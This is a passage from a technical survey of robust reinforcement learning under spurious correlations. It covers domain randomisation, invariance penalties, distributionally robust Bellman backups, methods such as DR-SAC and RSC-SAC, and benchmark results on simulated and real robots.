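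over random pairs of images. Here $\hat R$ is the predicted reward, $\hat P_i$ is the predicted distribution of the next vector after image $i$, and $W_2$ measures the distance between two such distributions. Two images of the same arm pose on different tables have the same reward and the same future, so the penalty pulls their vectors together. This version, called IBIT, doesn't need to know which environment an image came from.

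A second version, IBIT-REx, does need that label. It computes the error $L_e$ of the reward and transition predictions in each environment $e$ and minimises

$$\sum_{e=1}^{m} L_e + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(L_1,\dots,L_m),$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly to penalise differences between environments. A model that predicts well on blue tables and badly on striped ones pays for the difference.

Neither penalty can detect a correlation that holds in every training environment. If blue tables always came with nearby targets, images of blue and striped tables would differ in their rewards, and the first penalty would keep them apart. The prediction errors would also be similar in every environment, so the second penalty would have nothing to equalise. The penalties only help a network use variation that the designer has already supplied.

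### What the Sawyer and Jaco arms learned

Mozifian and colleagues first tested the method entirely in simulation, on four tasks for a Sawyer arm: reaching a target, pressing a button, opening a window and closing one. During training they randomised the background colour and the colour and texture of the table, but kept the appearance of the arm and the target constant. They trained each method ten times and tested the policies on colours and textures not used in training. One comparison method, DrQ, used the same randomised scenes and also shifted the images, but had no invariance penalty. Another used only the randomised scenes.

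Without a penalty, the policies fitted the training scenes and failed in new ones. Both versions of IBIT generalised better, though how well depended on the task and the settings. No method learned to open the window reliably. Mozifian and colleagues tuned the penalty weight separately for each task, with values from 0.13 to 0.8, and report that the methods were sensitive to such choices.

The other test used a real Jaco arm with seven joints. Mozifian and colleagues trained policies in simulation to reach a target, then ran the best policy from each method ten times on the arm. IBIT touched the target 8 times, IBIT-REx 7 times and DrQ 5 times. If IBIT and DrQ were equally good, a difference of three or more successes would occur by chance about 35% of the time. All three methods trained on randomised images, so the test measures the effect of adding the penalty, not the effect of randomisation.

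The training scenes contained no deliberate spurious correlation, so the experiments tested whether a policy copes with new colours. This is easier than learning to ignore a colour that used to predict the reward. Each task also had a single goal, because Mozifian and colleagues found several goals too hard to learn from images. The policies received the arm's joint angles as well as images, so if the target stayed in one place, a policy could reach it without using the images. Randomising the table does not prevent this, because it does not change the target's position.

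Even the decision to keep the target's appearance constant depends on the designer's judgement. Tobin and colleagues randomised the target's colour, so their detector learned to ignore colour. Mozifian and colleagues kept it fixed, so their policies could rely on it. Each choice is sensible for its task, but randomisation provides no way to decide between them.

### Camera position and table height matter more than colour

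A much larger study now compares the factors individually. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, worked with a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. For each of five tasks they trained it to imitate 100 simulated demonstrations, and then tested it on a real two-armed robot. The whole study took more than 10,000 real trials. Averaged over the tasks, the real success rates were:

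| What varied between training episodes | Real success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.2% |
| Irrelevant objects | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 12.9% |
| Background textures | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 20.8% |
| Table height | 26.6% |
| Table height, camera position and background | 34.2% |
| All five | 37.8% |

Randomising the table height, which Tobin and colleagues had kept fixed, helped most. Jin and colleagues suggest that varying the geometry strengthens the link between the model's visual input and its movements. This fits the causal account. With one table height and one camera position, each point in the image corresponds to one reaching movement, which the model can memorise. Varying the height or camera position breaks this correspondence, so the model has to use other evidence about where things are.

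The ranking probably doesn't carry over to other robots. Adding irrelevant objects made little difference here but was essential for Tobin and colleagues' detector. Randomising a factor helps when reality differs from the simulator in that factor and the policy is sensitive to the difference, and both conditions vary between laboratories.

Jin and colleagues also compared drawing a factor once per episode with redrawing it at every step. Redrawing at every step raised average real success from 15.4% to 21.0% for the background and from 20.8% to 26.7% for the camera position, but made little difference for lighting. Redrawing the background may help because it stops the model from using a constant background to identify a demonstration and reproduce the movements memorised from it.

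*Physical AI* (2026), an overview of the field, recommends redrawing parameters as often as they vary in reality. The result for camera position goes against that advice, since no real camera jumps at every step, and supports the view that visual variation need not be realistic. The advice makes more sense for physical parameters, because a policy with memory could not learn the friction from the first push if it changed at every step.

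These comparisons all used imitation, but Jin and colleagues also tested reinforcement learning. They started from an imitation-trained model that succeeded in 5.6% of real trials. Reinforcement learning in a simulator whose appearance never changed raised this to 33.4%, and adding randomisation raised it to 42.8%. Much of the gain therefore came without randomisation. One plausible reason is that a robot that acts for itself makes mistakes the demonstrators never made, and so sees more varied situations.

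### Fitting the randomisation to recorded data

A designer who has recordings from the real system can use them to choose the distribution of parameters. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* analyses a method that looks for the distribution $p$ under which the recorded transitions are most likely:

$$\max_p \sum_{(s,a,s')} \log\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p}\big[P_\xi(s' \mid s,a)\big].$$

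In the main analysis $p$ is Gaussian, and the method estimates its mean and covariance. If the simulator can reproduce the real system exactly and the recordings are informative enough, then under some technical conditions the estimated mean converges to the true parameters and the estimated covariance shrinks to zero as the data accumulate.

With enough data, the randomisation disappears. This is ideal if the real system is fixed but unknown, but it is a problem if a hidden cause may change later. In the driving example, recordings from ordinary days would set the agreement between brightness and traffic at 95%, and a policy trained on the fitted simulator would rely fully on brightness.

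When the recordings are less informative, the fitted distribution converges to a set of distributions that explain them equally well. For example, if a robot only ever pushed a puck slowly, the recordings might determine the product of the puck's mass and friction but not either one separately. Nothing in the data then favours one distribution in the set over another, although the choice may matter a great deal once the robot pushes harder.

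If no setting of the simulator matches reality, a weaker guarantee remains. Let $\Delta$ be the largest total-variation distance, over all states and actions, between the fitted and real distributions of the next state. For a task of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1,

$$\text{shortfall in reality} \;\le\; \text{shortfall in the fitted simulator} + 4H^2\Delta,$$

where the shortfall is the difference between the policy's return and the best achievable return. Over 100 steps the return cannot exceed 100, so the bound gives no information once $\Delta$ reaches $1/400$. The analysis also assumes that the recorded state contains everything relevant, which rules out action confounding of the kind in the doctor's records.

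Theory also offers some support for randomising without such a fit. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* cites a result by Chen and colleagues for $M$ clearly distinguishable candidate simulators, one of which is the real system. The shortfall of the best policy for a uniform mixture grows at most in proportion to $M^3\log(MH)$, where $H$ is the length of the task. The bound grows only logarithmically with $H$ because a policy with memory can identify the simulator early on, but it grows with the cube of $M$, so it is much weaker for long lists of candidates.

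*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) compares randomisation with robust control, which designs for the worst plausible system. It considers linear systems with quadratic costs, whose parameters the designer estimates from $N$ samples. With a well-chosen distribution around the estimate, randomisation eventually improves with more data as fast as any method can, matching a controller that treats the estimate as exact. The upper bound for robust control also shrinks like $1/N$, but with a worse constant. When data are scarce, robust control has an advantage over the controller that treats the estimate as exact, because it can stabilise the system with a rougher estimate. These results all concern uncertainty about a fixed system.

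### Correlations that survive randomisation

The most obvious way for a correlation to survive randomisation is for the designer to leave out a factor. Peng and colleagues measured the effect by holding one factor fixed in training and testing on the real arm. Success fell from 89% to 64% with fixed arm masses, 48% with fixed puck friction, 29% with a fixed delay between actions and 25% without sensor noise, even though the simulator still varied everything else.

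A factor can also be on the list and vary widely, but remain correlated with something that matters to the task. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, built an example with a real robot arm and a bookshelf. The robot had to pull out a book horizontally if nothing lay on top of it and vertically if another book did. The human demonstrations contained both movements equally often, but each movement occurred more often with one background colour. With a white background, which usually accompanied the horizontal pull, the trained policy succeeded in only 44% of 25 trials. It often pulled horizontally even when another book lay on top, causing that book to fall.

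The policy learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, but the correlation has the same form as the one between brightness and traffic. To break the correlation by randomisation, the designer would have had to choose the background independently of whether a book lay on top.

Agia corrected the problem with a method called CUPID, without specifying that the background was the cause. CUPID runs the trained policy, records its successes and failures, and estimates how much each demonstration contributed to them. It flagged horizontal pulls in front of a white background as harmful. Training on the curated demonstrations raised the success rate to 84%. A rival method, which trained a classifier to tell failed attempts from successful ones, attributed the failures to the stacked book instead, because they tended to occur when one was present.

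This kind of curation needs trials in conditions where the shortcut fails, and at least some demonstrations that go against the correlation. Without any vertical pulls in front of a white background, the dataset could not have been rebalanced. Domain randomisation can create the missing combinations, but only if someone thinks to vary the background and does so often enough to change what the policy learns.

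Finally, the simulator may lack the mechanism that causes the failure. *SPiDR* (2025) gives an example where a robot must keep its expected cost, such as damage from collisions, below a limit. Of its two actions, the one that earns more reward stays within the limit in every simulator but slightly exceeds it in reality. A policy trained on any mix of these simulators always takes that action, so it is unsafe however close the simulators are to the real system. Training for the worst of these simulators would not help, because the violation occurs in none of them.

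## Control tasks with altered physics

Unlike domain randomisation, distributionally robust training with a ball around the nominal model doesn't need a list of the changes to prepare for. Researchers usually test it on simulated control tasks whose physics they alter after training, for example by lengthening a pendulum or weakening a spacecraft's engine.

### A worst case at every step

For a distance $D$ between probability distributions and a radius $\sigma$, the ball allows the opponent, at each state and action, any next-state distribution in

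$$\mathcal{U}(s,a) = \{\,p : D\big(p, P^0(\cdot \mid s,a)\big) \le \sigma\,\}.$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman equation. It sets the value of a state equal to the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted average value of the next state. The robust version replaces that average with its worst case:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p\,\in\,\mathcal{U}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s') \Big].$$

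The equation is correct because an opponent who wants to minimise the return can make all the later values as low as possible at once, and then pick the worst distribution over them. This works because the opponent's choice at one state does not limit its choices at others, and lowering the value of a later state never raises the value of the current one. A program can solve the equation by starting from any guess for $V$ and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Each application multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the guesses converge as they do in ordinary reinforcement learning.

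One application to one state is called a backup. Suppose an action leads to states worth 10, 4 and 0 with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The ordinary average is 8.4. With a total-variation radius of 0.2, the opponent moves 0.2 of probability from the best state to the worst. The probabilities become 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and the average falls to 6.4. The robust value of the action is its immediate reward plus $\gamma \times 6.4$.

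### Replacing the opponent with one number

With three next states the worst case is easy to find. In a continuous state space, the opponent has infinitely many distributions to choose from, and a program cannot search them directly. For some distances, however, an equivalent "dual" problem has only one unknown. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^0) = \sum_{s'} p(s') \log \frac{p(s')}{p^0(s')}.$$

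For a KL ball of radius $\delta$, the worst average equals

$$\max_{\beta \ge 0}\Big\{ -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P^0}\big[e^{-V(s')/\beta}\big] - \beta\delta \Big\}.$$

In the example above, a radius of 0.15 gives a best $\beta$ of about 7.5 and a worst average of 6.34. Multiplying each nominal probability by $e^{-V/\beta}$ and rescaling gives the corresponding distribution, with probabilities of about 0.57, 0.16 and 0.27 instead of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

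This makes training practical because the program searches for a single number and the expectation uses only the nominal model. Training therefore needs only samples from the training environment, with no simulation of the altered ones.

Total variation has a dual as well. Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty*, give it as

$$\max_{\tau}\Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P^0}\big[\min(V(s'),\tau)\big] - \sigma\big(\tau - \min_{s'} V(s')\big) \Big\}.$$

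With $\tau = 10$ this is $8.4 - 0.2 \times 10 = 6.4$, as before.

Huang and colleagues point out that a total-variation opponent, unlike a KL opponent, can move probability to states that an action never reaches in the nominal model. Suppose that in this model a second, safe action always leads to a state worth 7. The KL opponent cannot change that outcome, so the safe action is worth 7 and the risky one 6.34. The total-variation opponent can send the agent to the state worth 0 with probability 0.2, which lowers the safe action's value to 5.6, so the risky action still has the higher value, at 6.4.

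For spurious correlations, this means a KL ball protects only against combinations that already occur in training. If crowded roads after dark have probability zero in the nominal model, they also have probability zero in every model in the KL ball, whatever its radius.

### DR-SAC on five simulated tasks

*DR-SAC* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the KL dual to make a popular algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), robust. SAC trains a critic alongside the policy (the actor), as Peng and colleagues did for their robot arm, and also rewards the policy for keeping some randomness. DR-SAC learns offline, from a fixed set of a million recorded transitions.

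The logarithm in the KL dual causes a difficulty here. Estimating it properly takes several next states for the same state and action, and recordings of a continuous system almost never contain the same pair twice. The total-variation dual avoids this problem because it is linear in the nominal distribution. DR-SAC generates the missing samples instead, by repeating the following steps:

1. Train a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate plausible next states for a given state and action.
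2. Draw several next states from it for each recorded state and action in a batch.
3. Adjust another network, $g(s,a)$, which outputs a value of $\beta$ for every state and action, to make the dual expression as large as possible on average.
4. Move the critic's prediction towards the robust backup, using $\beta = g(s,a)$.
5. Adjust the policy towards actions that the critic rates highly.

The network $g$ greatly reduces training time. On the Pendulum task, training took 260 minutes when $\beta$ was solved for separately at each state and action, 4.7 minutes with DR-SAC, and 1.7 minutes with ordinary SAC. Cui and colleagues prove that an exact version of DR-SAC converges to the best robust policy when the number of actions is finite. The proof does not cover the practical version, which uses neural networks and continuous actions.

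Agents trained on five standard tasks, and the environments were then altered. In Pendulum, the length, mass and gravity changed. In Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the observations became noisy and random actions sometimes replaced the chosen ones. Engine power and wind varied in LunarLander, joint damping and observation noise in Reacher (a two-jointed arm), and joint stiffness and damping in HalfCheetah (a running robot).

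| Task | Change after training | DR-SAC's reward compared with SAC's |
|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | Engine power reduced by 30% | 9.8 times as high |
| Cartpole | Strong observation noise | More than 75% higher |
| Pendulum | Mass changed by 120% | More than 40% higher |
| Pendulum | Length changed by 20% | 35% higher |
| HalfCheetah | Front-joint stiffness changed by 80% | Up to 10% higher |
| HalfCheetah | Back-joint damping changed by up to 50% | Over 6,300, against under 5,950 |

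The factor of 9.8 is an outlier, as most of the other gains that Cui and colleagues highlight are between about 5% and 75%. A ratio also becomes very large when the lower score is close to zero. With a 20% change in engine power, DR-SAC averaged 240 and every other method stayed below 180. If DR-SAC scored no more than 240 after the 30% cut, a factor of 9.8 means that SAC scored less than 25.

SAC is a fair baseline for DR-SAC because both methods train several critics and use the lowest estimate, which guards against overrating actions that are rare in the data. Chenreddy and Delage (2026) extend this precaution in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* with uncertainty sets over the estimated values of actions. The precaution protects against scarce or biased data, not changed physics, so the difference between DR-SAC and SAC comes mainly from the robust backup.

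The other main comparison is with robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI), introduced by Panaganti and colleagues in 2022, which learns action values under a total-variation set. RFQI was about as robust as DR-SAC in some tests but took far longer to train (93 minutes against DR-SAC's 4 on Cartpole, 238 against 36 on LunarLander and 159 against 32 on Reacher). It performed poorly on Pendulum and HalfCheetah even with the physics unchanged. Cui and colleagues suggest this is because RFQI stays close to the recorded behaviour, which in these data included many random actions.

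The choice of radius probably favoured DR-SAC. For each task, Cui and colleagues trained DR-SAC with several radii and kept the most robust result, but a designer who doesn't know what will change cannot tune the radius this way. They then used the same value for RFQI, although DR-SAC's radius measures KL divergence and RFQI's measures total variation. On Cartpole the value was 0.75, which lets a total-variation adversary move three quarters of the probability to any outcomes.

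It is also unclear why a KL ball helps on Pendulum, which is deterministic. A KL ball around a deterministic model contains only that model, whatever the radius, so it never includes a longer pendulum. The protection probably comes from error in the autoencoder, which predicts a narrow spread of next states instead of the single true one. DR-SAC kept its advantage over a range of autoencoder sizes, but the radius does not correspond clearly to a change in the pendulum's length.

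All these tests change a physical constant or add noise, and none changes a correlation between two parts of the state. The recorded actions came from policies trained on the same task, mixed with random actions, so the data contain no action confounding either. The results are evidence that robust backups help with moderately altered physics, but they provide little evidence about robustness to confounders.

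### One cause that moves many transitions

The robust Bellman equation depends on the uncertainty set being $(s,a)$-rectangular. *The Geometry of Robust Value Functions* (2022) also describes $s$-rectangular sets, in which the opponent chooses separately for each state, but its choices for different actions in that state can depend on one another.

Both kinds of uncertainty set work with dynamic programming, which solves a long decision problem one step at a time. If the opponent's choices at different states constrain each other, the worst case at one state depends on its choices at other states, and dynamic programming generally fails. Finding the best robust policy for an arbitrary uncertainty set is NP-hard, as *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) notes, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general.

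A hidden common cause creates such constraints. For example, a drone might fly to a village and back on a day when the wind blows steadily from either the east or the west. Each leg succeeds with probability 0.9 with a tailwind and 0.5 with a headwind, so the round trip succeeds with probability $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$ in either wind. A rectangular opponent chooses the wind separately for each leg, so it can impose a headwind on both and lower the probability to 0.25.

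If we add a sheltered route on which each of the two legs succeeds with probability 0.6, the whole route succeeds with probability 0.36. The open route is better in both winds that can occur, but rectangular training produces a policy that takes the sheltered one. Its probability of success is 0.09 lower because the training guards against a wind that reverses at the village, which cannot happen.

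The altered physics in DR-SAC's tests has the same structure. A weak engine is weak every time it fires, but the rectangular set also includes environments where it is weak only at the worst moments. Robust training can still help, but it also prepares the policy for many changes that cannot happen.

One partial solution keeps dynamic programming but lets transitions share their uncertainty. *Robust Markov Decision Process* builds every transition distribution from a small number of factors, so when the opponent changes a factor, every transition that uses it changes. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* treat uncertainty sets built this way, called "$r$-rectangular", as a special class outside the usual rectangular ones. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) combines both kinds of set, using shared factors in one group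 of states and separate choices in the rest. In one of its examples, a single parameter controls the transitions out of two states.

### Changing only the mixture

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, restrict the opponent in another way. They assume that every transition distribution is a weighted average of $d$ known distributions, called modes:

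$$P^0(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \theta_i^0\, \phi_i(s' \mid s,a).$$

The opponent may change the weights $\theta$ but not the modes, and $\theta$ must stay within a radius $\rho$ of $\theta^0$. If each mode describes what happens for one value of a confounder, then $\theta$ is the confounder's distribution, and the formula is the averaged transition model $P_q$ from the beginning of this report.

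Liu and Xu compare their mixture set with a total-variation ball in an example with three possible next states. The modes are $(0.7, 0.1, 0.2)$ and $(0.1, 0.7, 0.2)$, and equal weights give the nominal distribution $(0.4, 0.4, 0.2)$. Changing the weights by $\rho$ moves the transition distribution by a total-variation distance of $0.6\rho$. (The paper prints $0.8\rho$, but this error does not affect the argument.) The mixture set is a line segment on which the third state always has probability 0.2, but any ball that covers the segment also contains distributions that give this state a different probability.

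Suppose the three states in a backup are worth 10, 8 and 0, and $\rho = 0.25$. The nominal average is 7.2. The worst distribution in the mixture set is $(0.25, 0.55, 0.2)$, with an average of 6.9. The smallest ball that covers the set has radius 0.15, and its worst distribution moves that much probability from the best state to the worst, which lowers the average to 5.7. Most of this drop comes from raising the probability of the worst state, which the hidden cause cannot affect.

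The remedy is only partial, because Liu and Xu's opponent still chooses new weights for every state and action. It can give the drone an east wind on one leg and a west wind on the other, so the worst case remains 0.25. Their uncertainty set fits a hidden cause whose distribution can differ from step to step and from state to state, but not one that stays fixed for an episode. The opponent's freedom to choose weights separately for each state and action also makes a robust Bellman equation possible.

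The method also requires the modes to be known, and its protection depends on them. If all the modes are identical, changing the weights has no effect and the set contains only the nominal model. With enough suitably chosen modes, a version of the method reproduces the ordinary rectangular set. Liu and Xu therefore do not claim that their sets are always better.

Liu and Xu ran their experiments on a simulated problem with five states and three steps. Robust policies did better than non-robust ones when the weights changed a lot, but the experiments did not include a rectangular ball, so they do not test the advantage that the example illustrates. Liu and Xu leave open how to find suitable modes for complex simulators and what happens when the modes are wrong. Later methods, discussed in the following sections, either use a causal model to shape the set or derive its size from confounded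 data.

### From the average to the worst tail

Domain randomisation can avoid the drone's problem. If the simulator draws the wind once per flight, the drone never meets a headwind in both directions, so every transition changes consistently. Ordinary randomisation maximises the average return, which does not make the policy cautious. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) describes an algorithm, EPOpt, that instead maximises the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the randomised environments. This average is the conditional value at risk (CVaR). A related measure, value at risk, is only the return at the edge of that fraction, so it does not reflect how much worse the other returns in the fraction are. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) makes this objection for policies with uncertain rewards.

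Training on the worst tail is itself a form of distributionally robust training, because

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[J(\pi,P_\xi)\big] = \min_{q}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim q}\big[J(\pi,P_\xi)\big] \quad\text{with}\quad q(\xi) \le \frac{\rho(\xi)}{\alpha}.$$

Here $\rho(\xi)$ is again the designer's distribution over simulator parameters. The opponent can make any environment up to $1/\alpha$ times as likely, but it cannot add environments or change the physics during an episode. When $\alpha = 1$, it cannot change the distribution, so the objective is ordinary domain randomisation. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the objective approaches the worst return among the environments that the designer included. *Bootstrapping Expectiles in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses another intermediate method. It trains on randomised environments but replaces ordinary values with expectiles, averages that here give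 more weight to bad outcomes.

The driving example shows what the choice of $\alpha$ does. Suppose the simulator has two kinds of environment. In 95% of cases brightness follows the usual pattern, and in 5% the pattern is reversed. Following brightness earns 1 in the usual environments and 0 in the reversed ones, while following the sensor earns 0.80 on average in both. For $\alpha$ of at least 0.05, the average over the worst tail is

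$$\frac{\alpha - 0.05}{\alpha} = 1 - \frac{0.05}{\alpha}$$

for following brightness and 0.80 for following the sensor. The sensor is therefore better when $\alpha$ is below 25%.

This works only if the algorithm ranks environments rather than single episodes. The sensor is wrong in 20% of episodes, so over the worst 25% of episodes, following the sensor averages 0.2 and following brightness averages 0.8, which reverses the preference. With only one episode per environment, the algorithm cannot distinguish a policy that fails in that environment from one that was unlucky, so it needs several episodes for each simulator setting.

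### When average and worst-case training agree

Average and worst-case training lead to the same policy if one policy is best in every environment. A policy with memory can be nearly the best in every environment if it can identify the environment early and without losing much return, as the robot arm did when it inferred the puck's friction from its first push. The two kinds of training also lead to the same policy if the opponent lowers every policy's return by the same amount, as in the driving example, where following brightness remained the best policy under total-variation balls up to a radius of 0.45.

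If the list of environments is finite and policies may be random, the minimax theorem implies that a policy with the best worst-case performance also maximises average performance under some weighting of the environments. In principle, domain randomisation with the right weights can therefore reproduce worst-case training, although other policies may tie with it under those weights. The right weights are difficult to find. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) notes that when a model has many continuous parameters, uniform randomisation has an exponentially small chance of drawing one close to reality. The designer then needs strong prior knowledge to choose a better distribution, while worst-case training needs only the set of possible environments.

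The methods can lead to different policies when a policy can do better in common environments by doing badly in rare ones. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) describes averaging as acceptable when designers can check that average performance carries over to deployment, but not when safety or regulation requires good performance in rare cases too. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) argues for averaging because it can produce less conservative controllers that still keep a linear system stable with high probability.

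If the set includes an environment in which every policy fails, the worst-case training objective does not favour any policy over another, because they all have the same worst return.

Practical difficulties can also matter more than the objective. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, a policy trained by randomisation with poorly chosen parameters did worse than an adversarially trained one, even when tested in the environments the randomised policy had trained on. The paper attributes this partly to the difficulty of optimising average performance.

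## Driving and manipulation tasks with correlated states

Ding and colleagues designed eight tasks in which parts of the state are correlated and the conditions behind that correlation change after training. The altered-physics tests do not change these conditions. They used the eight tasks to compare a confounder-aware method with several existing robust methods. Their 2023 paper also introduced the formal model of state confounding. Later papers extended the model, retested the method and used learned causal graphs in related problems.

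### Only the confounder may change

In a state-confounded decision process, the state is a list of $n$ numbers, such as the brightness, the number of nearby cars and the agent's own speed. At each step a hidden variable $c_t$ takes a value from a distribution $P^c_t$, and every component of the next state may depend on it:

$$s^i_{t+1} = f^i_t(s_t, a_t, c_t, \varepsilon^i_t) \quad \text{for } i = 1,\dots,n.$$

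Here $\varepsilon^i_t$ is random noise, drawn independently for each component. Any ordinary Markov decision process can be written in this form, so the definition alone adds no restrictions.

The robust version protects only against changes in the confounder's distribution. The opponent may replace each $P^c_t$ with any distribution within distance $\sigma$ of it, for example by making concert nights more common. It cannot change the mechanisms $f^i_t$, so it cannot make the brakes fail.

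The model also assumes that the reward $r_t(s_t,a_t)$ depends only on the visible state and the action. A concert can still lower the reward by filling the road with cars, because the cars are part of the visible state. But the model would not apply if the police fined speeding more heavily on concert nights, because the same visible state and action would then earn different rewards on different nights.

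Here the road really is crowded, which affects later states as well as what the agent sees. Robustness to false observations is a different problem, because the adversary alters only the agent's observations and the road stays the same.

The opponent picks one distribution per time step, which applies to all states and actions at that step. This restricts the opponent more than a rectangular set does, but it does not solve the drone's problem, because the wind can still change between the two legs. The Bellman equation that Ding and colleagues derive also requires a somewhat stronger opponent than their definition allows. Their proof takes the minimum separately for each next state, which is valid in general only if the distribution may differ between states at the same step.

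### A problem that the usual ball gets wrong

Ding and colleagues' main theorem compares this robust version with standard distributionally robust training. They prove that if the confounder's distribution can shift by more than one half in total variation, then in some problems of length $T$ the standard robust policy earns at least $T/8$ less than the best policy in the worst case. This holds for any radius the designer chooses for the standard uncertainty ball.

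The proof constructs one such problem. The state consists of two binary digits and starts at $(0,0)$. On the first step, the confounder sets the first digit and the agent's action sets the second, and the state then stays fixed. The agent gets a reward of 1 on each step where the digits match and 0 otherwise. In training, the confounder is always 0.

Let $q$ be the probability that the confounder is 1, and $p$ the probability that the agent picks action 0. The expected return is

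$$1 + (T-1)\big[\,p(1-q) + (1-p)q\,\big].$$

In training $q = 0$, so always picking action 0 earns the maximum, $T$. If the opponent can raise $q$ to $\sigma_2$, this policy's return falls to $1 + (T-1)(1-\sigma_2)$. Tossing a coin to choose the action earns $1 + (T-1)/2$ whatever $q$ is, so it does better when $\sigma_2$ exceeds one half.

Standard robust training never favours the coin toss. Whichever action the agent takes, the opponent can shift probability to a state where the digits differ. Action 0 still keeps part of its value, but action 1 has no value even in the nominal model, where it always leads to a mismatch. The standard policy therefore picks action 0 at every radius below 1. At a radius of 1 all policies tie, and the proof assumes that the agent still picks action 0.

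The published calculation is wrong when $\sigma_2$ is below $3/4$, because the confounder cannot then equal 1 three quarters of the time, as the calculation assumes. For these values the loss in this problem is $(T-1)(\sigma_2 - 1/2)$, which is almost zero when $\sigma_2$ is just above one half. The result still holds if the confounder already equals 1 a quarter of the time in training. A shift of just over one half then raises that proportion above three quarters, and the loss is at least $(T-1)/4$, which is at least $T/8$ for $T \ge 2$. The standard policy still picks action 0 at radii below $3/4$, and beyond that all policies tie.

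This existence result shows that no radius makes the standard ball safe in every problem, but it does not show how often real tasks resemble the constructed one. Unlike the brightness example, the constructed problem has no reliable cue that a better policy could follow. Its best robust policy is a coin toss, which earns only about half the maximum when nothing has shifted.

The coin toss works only because the opponent has to fix $q$ before it knows the action. An opponent that could respond to the action would set the confounder to 0 whenever the coin selected action 1. The coin toss would then do worse than always picking action 0 and would lose its advantage over the standard policy.

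### Swapping one number at a time

To solve the robust problem exactly, an algorithm would need to know the confounder and its effects, and the agent observes neither. Ding and colleagues therefore approximate the effect of changing the confounder with an algorithm called RSC-SAC, which adds generated data to ordinary soft actor-critic (SAC):

1. Act in the training environment and store every transition.
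2. Draw a batch of stored transitions and select a share $\beta$ of them at random.
3. In each selected transition, pick one component $i$ of the state at random and replace its value with the value from another sample $k$ in the batch. The algorithm chooses the $k$ that maximises
$$\frac{(s^i_t - s^i_k)^2}{\sum_{j\neq i}(s^j_t - s^j_k)^2}.$$
4. Give the altered state and the original action to a learned model, and store its predictions in place of the recorded next state and reward.
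5. Improve the model by reducing its prediction error, with a penalty on the number of links in its causal graph.
6. Update the policy with SAC on the mixture of real and generated transitions.

The ratio in step 3 favours a sample that differs greatly in the chosen component and little in the others. Suppose the state consists of brightness, traffic and speed, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and the current state is a busy day, $(1,\ 0.9,\ 0.5)$. If the algorithm picks brightness, a slightly darker busy day, $(0.9,\ 0.8,\ 0.5)$, has a ratio of 1. An empty night at the same speed, $(0,\ 0.1,\ 0.5)$, has a ratio of about 1.6, so the algorithm copies the night's brightness into the current state. The result is $(0,\ 0.9,\ 0.5)$, a busy night.

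This works even if the training data contains no busy nights, whereas training over a KL ball or reweighting recorded groups would require some.

However, the rule does not distinguish spurious correlations from real causal links, so a swap can break either. For example, while a gripper carries a cube, the cube's height depends on the gripper's. If the algorithm copies in the height of a cube lying on the table, the new state has the gripper holding a cube that is somewhere else. Choosing a similar sample makes such states less likely but does not rule them out. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that swaps sometimes destroy true causal links and reduce performance, and they leave this trade-off to future work.

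The causal graph in step 5 prevents the model from undoing the swap. A model that had learned to predict an empty road from darkness would remove the cars from the busy night one step later. The graph is a table of zeros and ones that records which parts of the current state and action the model may use to predict each part of the next state and the reward. The penalty pushes the model to drop unneeded inputs. Current traffic already predicts traffic a moment later, so the model can drop the link from brightness.

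A sparse graph is not necessarily causal. If two inputs carried exactly the same information throughout training, the model could keep either, and the penalty would not favour the true cause.

RSC-SAC maximises average performance on a mixture of real and altered data, as domain randomisation does, and $\beta$ controls how much of the mixture is altered. Unlike the robust problem that motivated it, RSC-SAC has no opponent, no radius and no search for the worst distribution of the confounder. It differs from domain randomisation mainly in that it tries every component in turn, whereas domain randomisation needs a designer to choose what to vary, such as brightness.

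### Eight tasks, two kinds of correlation

Ding and colleagues built four tasks in Carla, a driving simulator, and four in Robosuite, a simulator for robot arms. They distinguish two kinds of correlation. A distraction correlation links something the task requires to something irrelevant, such as a cube's position to its colour. The background in Agia's bookshelf test was also a distraction. A composition correlation links two things that both matter to the task, so the agent cannot ignore either.

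| Task | Kind | In training | In the shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Distraction | Many cars by day, none in the evening | The reverse |
| CarType | Distraction | Trucks are slow, motorcycles fast | The reverse |
| Lift | Distraction | Cube is green on the left, red on the right | The reverse |
| Wipe | Distraction | The slant of the dirty patch matches the cube's side | The reverse |
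| Behavior | Composition | Another car always accelerates | It always slows down to block the agent |
| Crossing | Composition | A pedestrian crosses only on green | The pedestrian crosses on red |
| Stack | Composition | Cube and plate lie on the same side | They lie on opposite sides |
| Door | Composition | Handle is low on near doors, high on far ones | The reverse |

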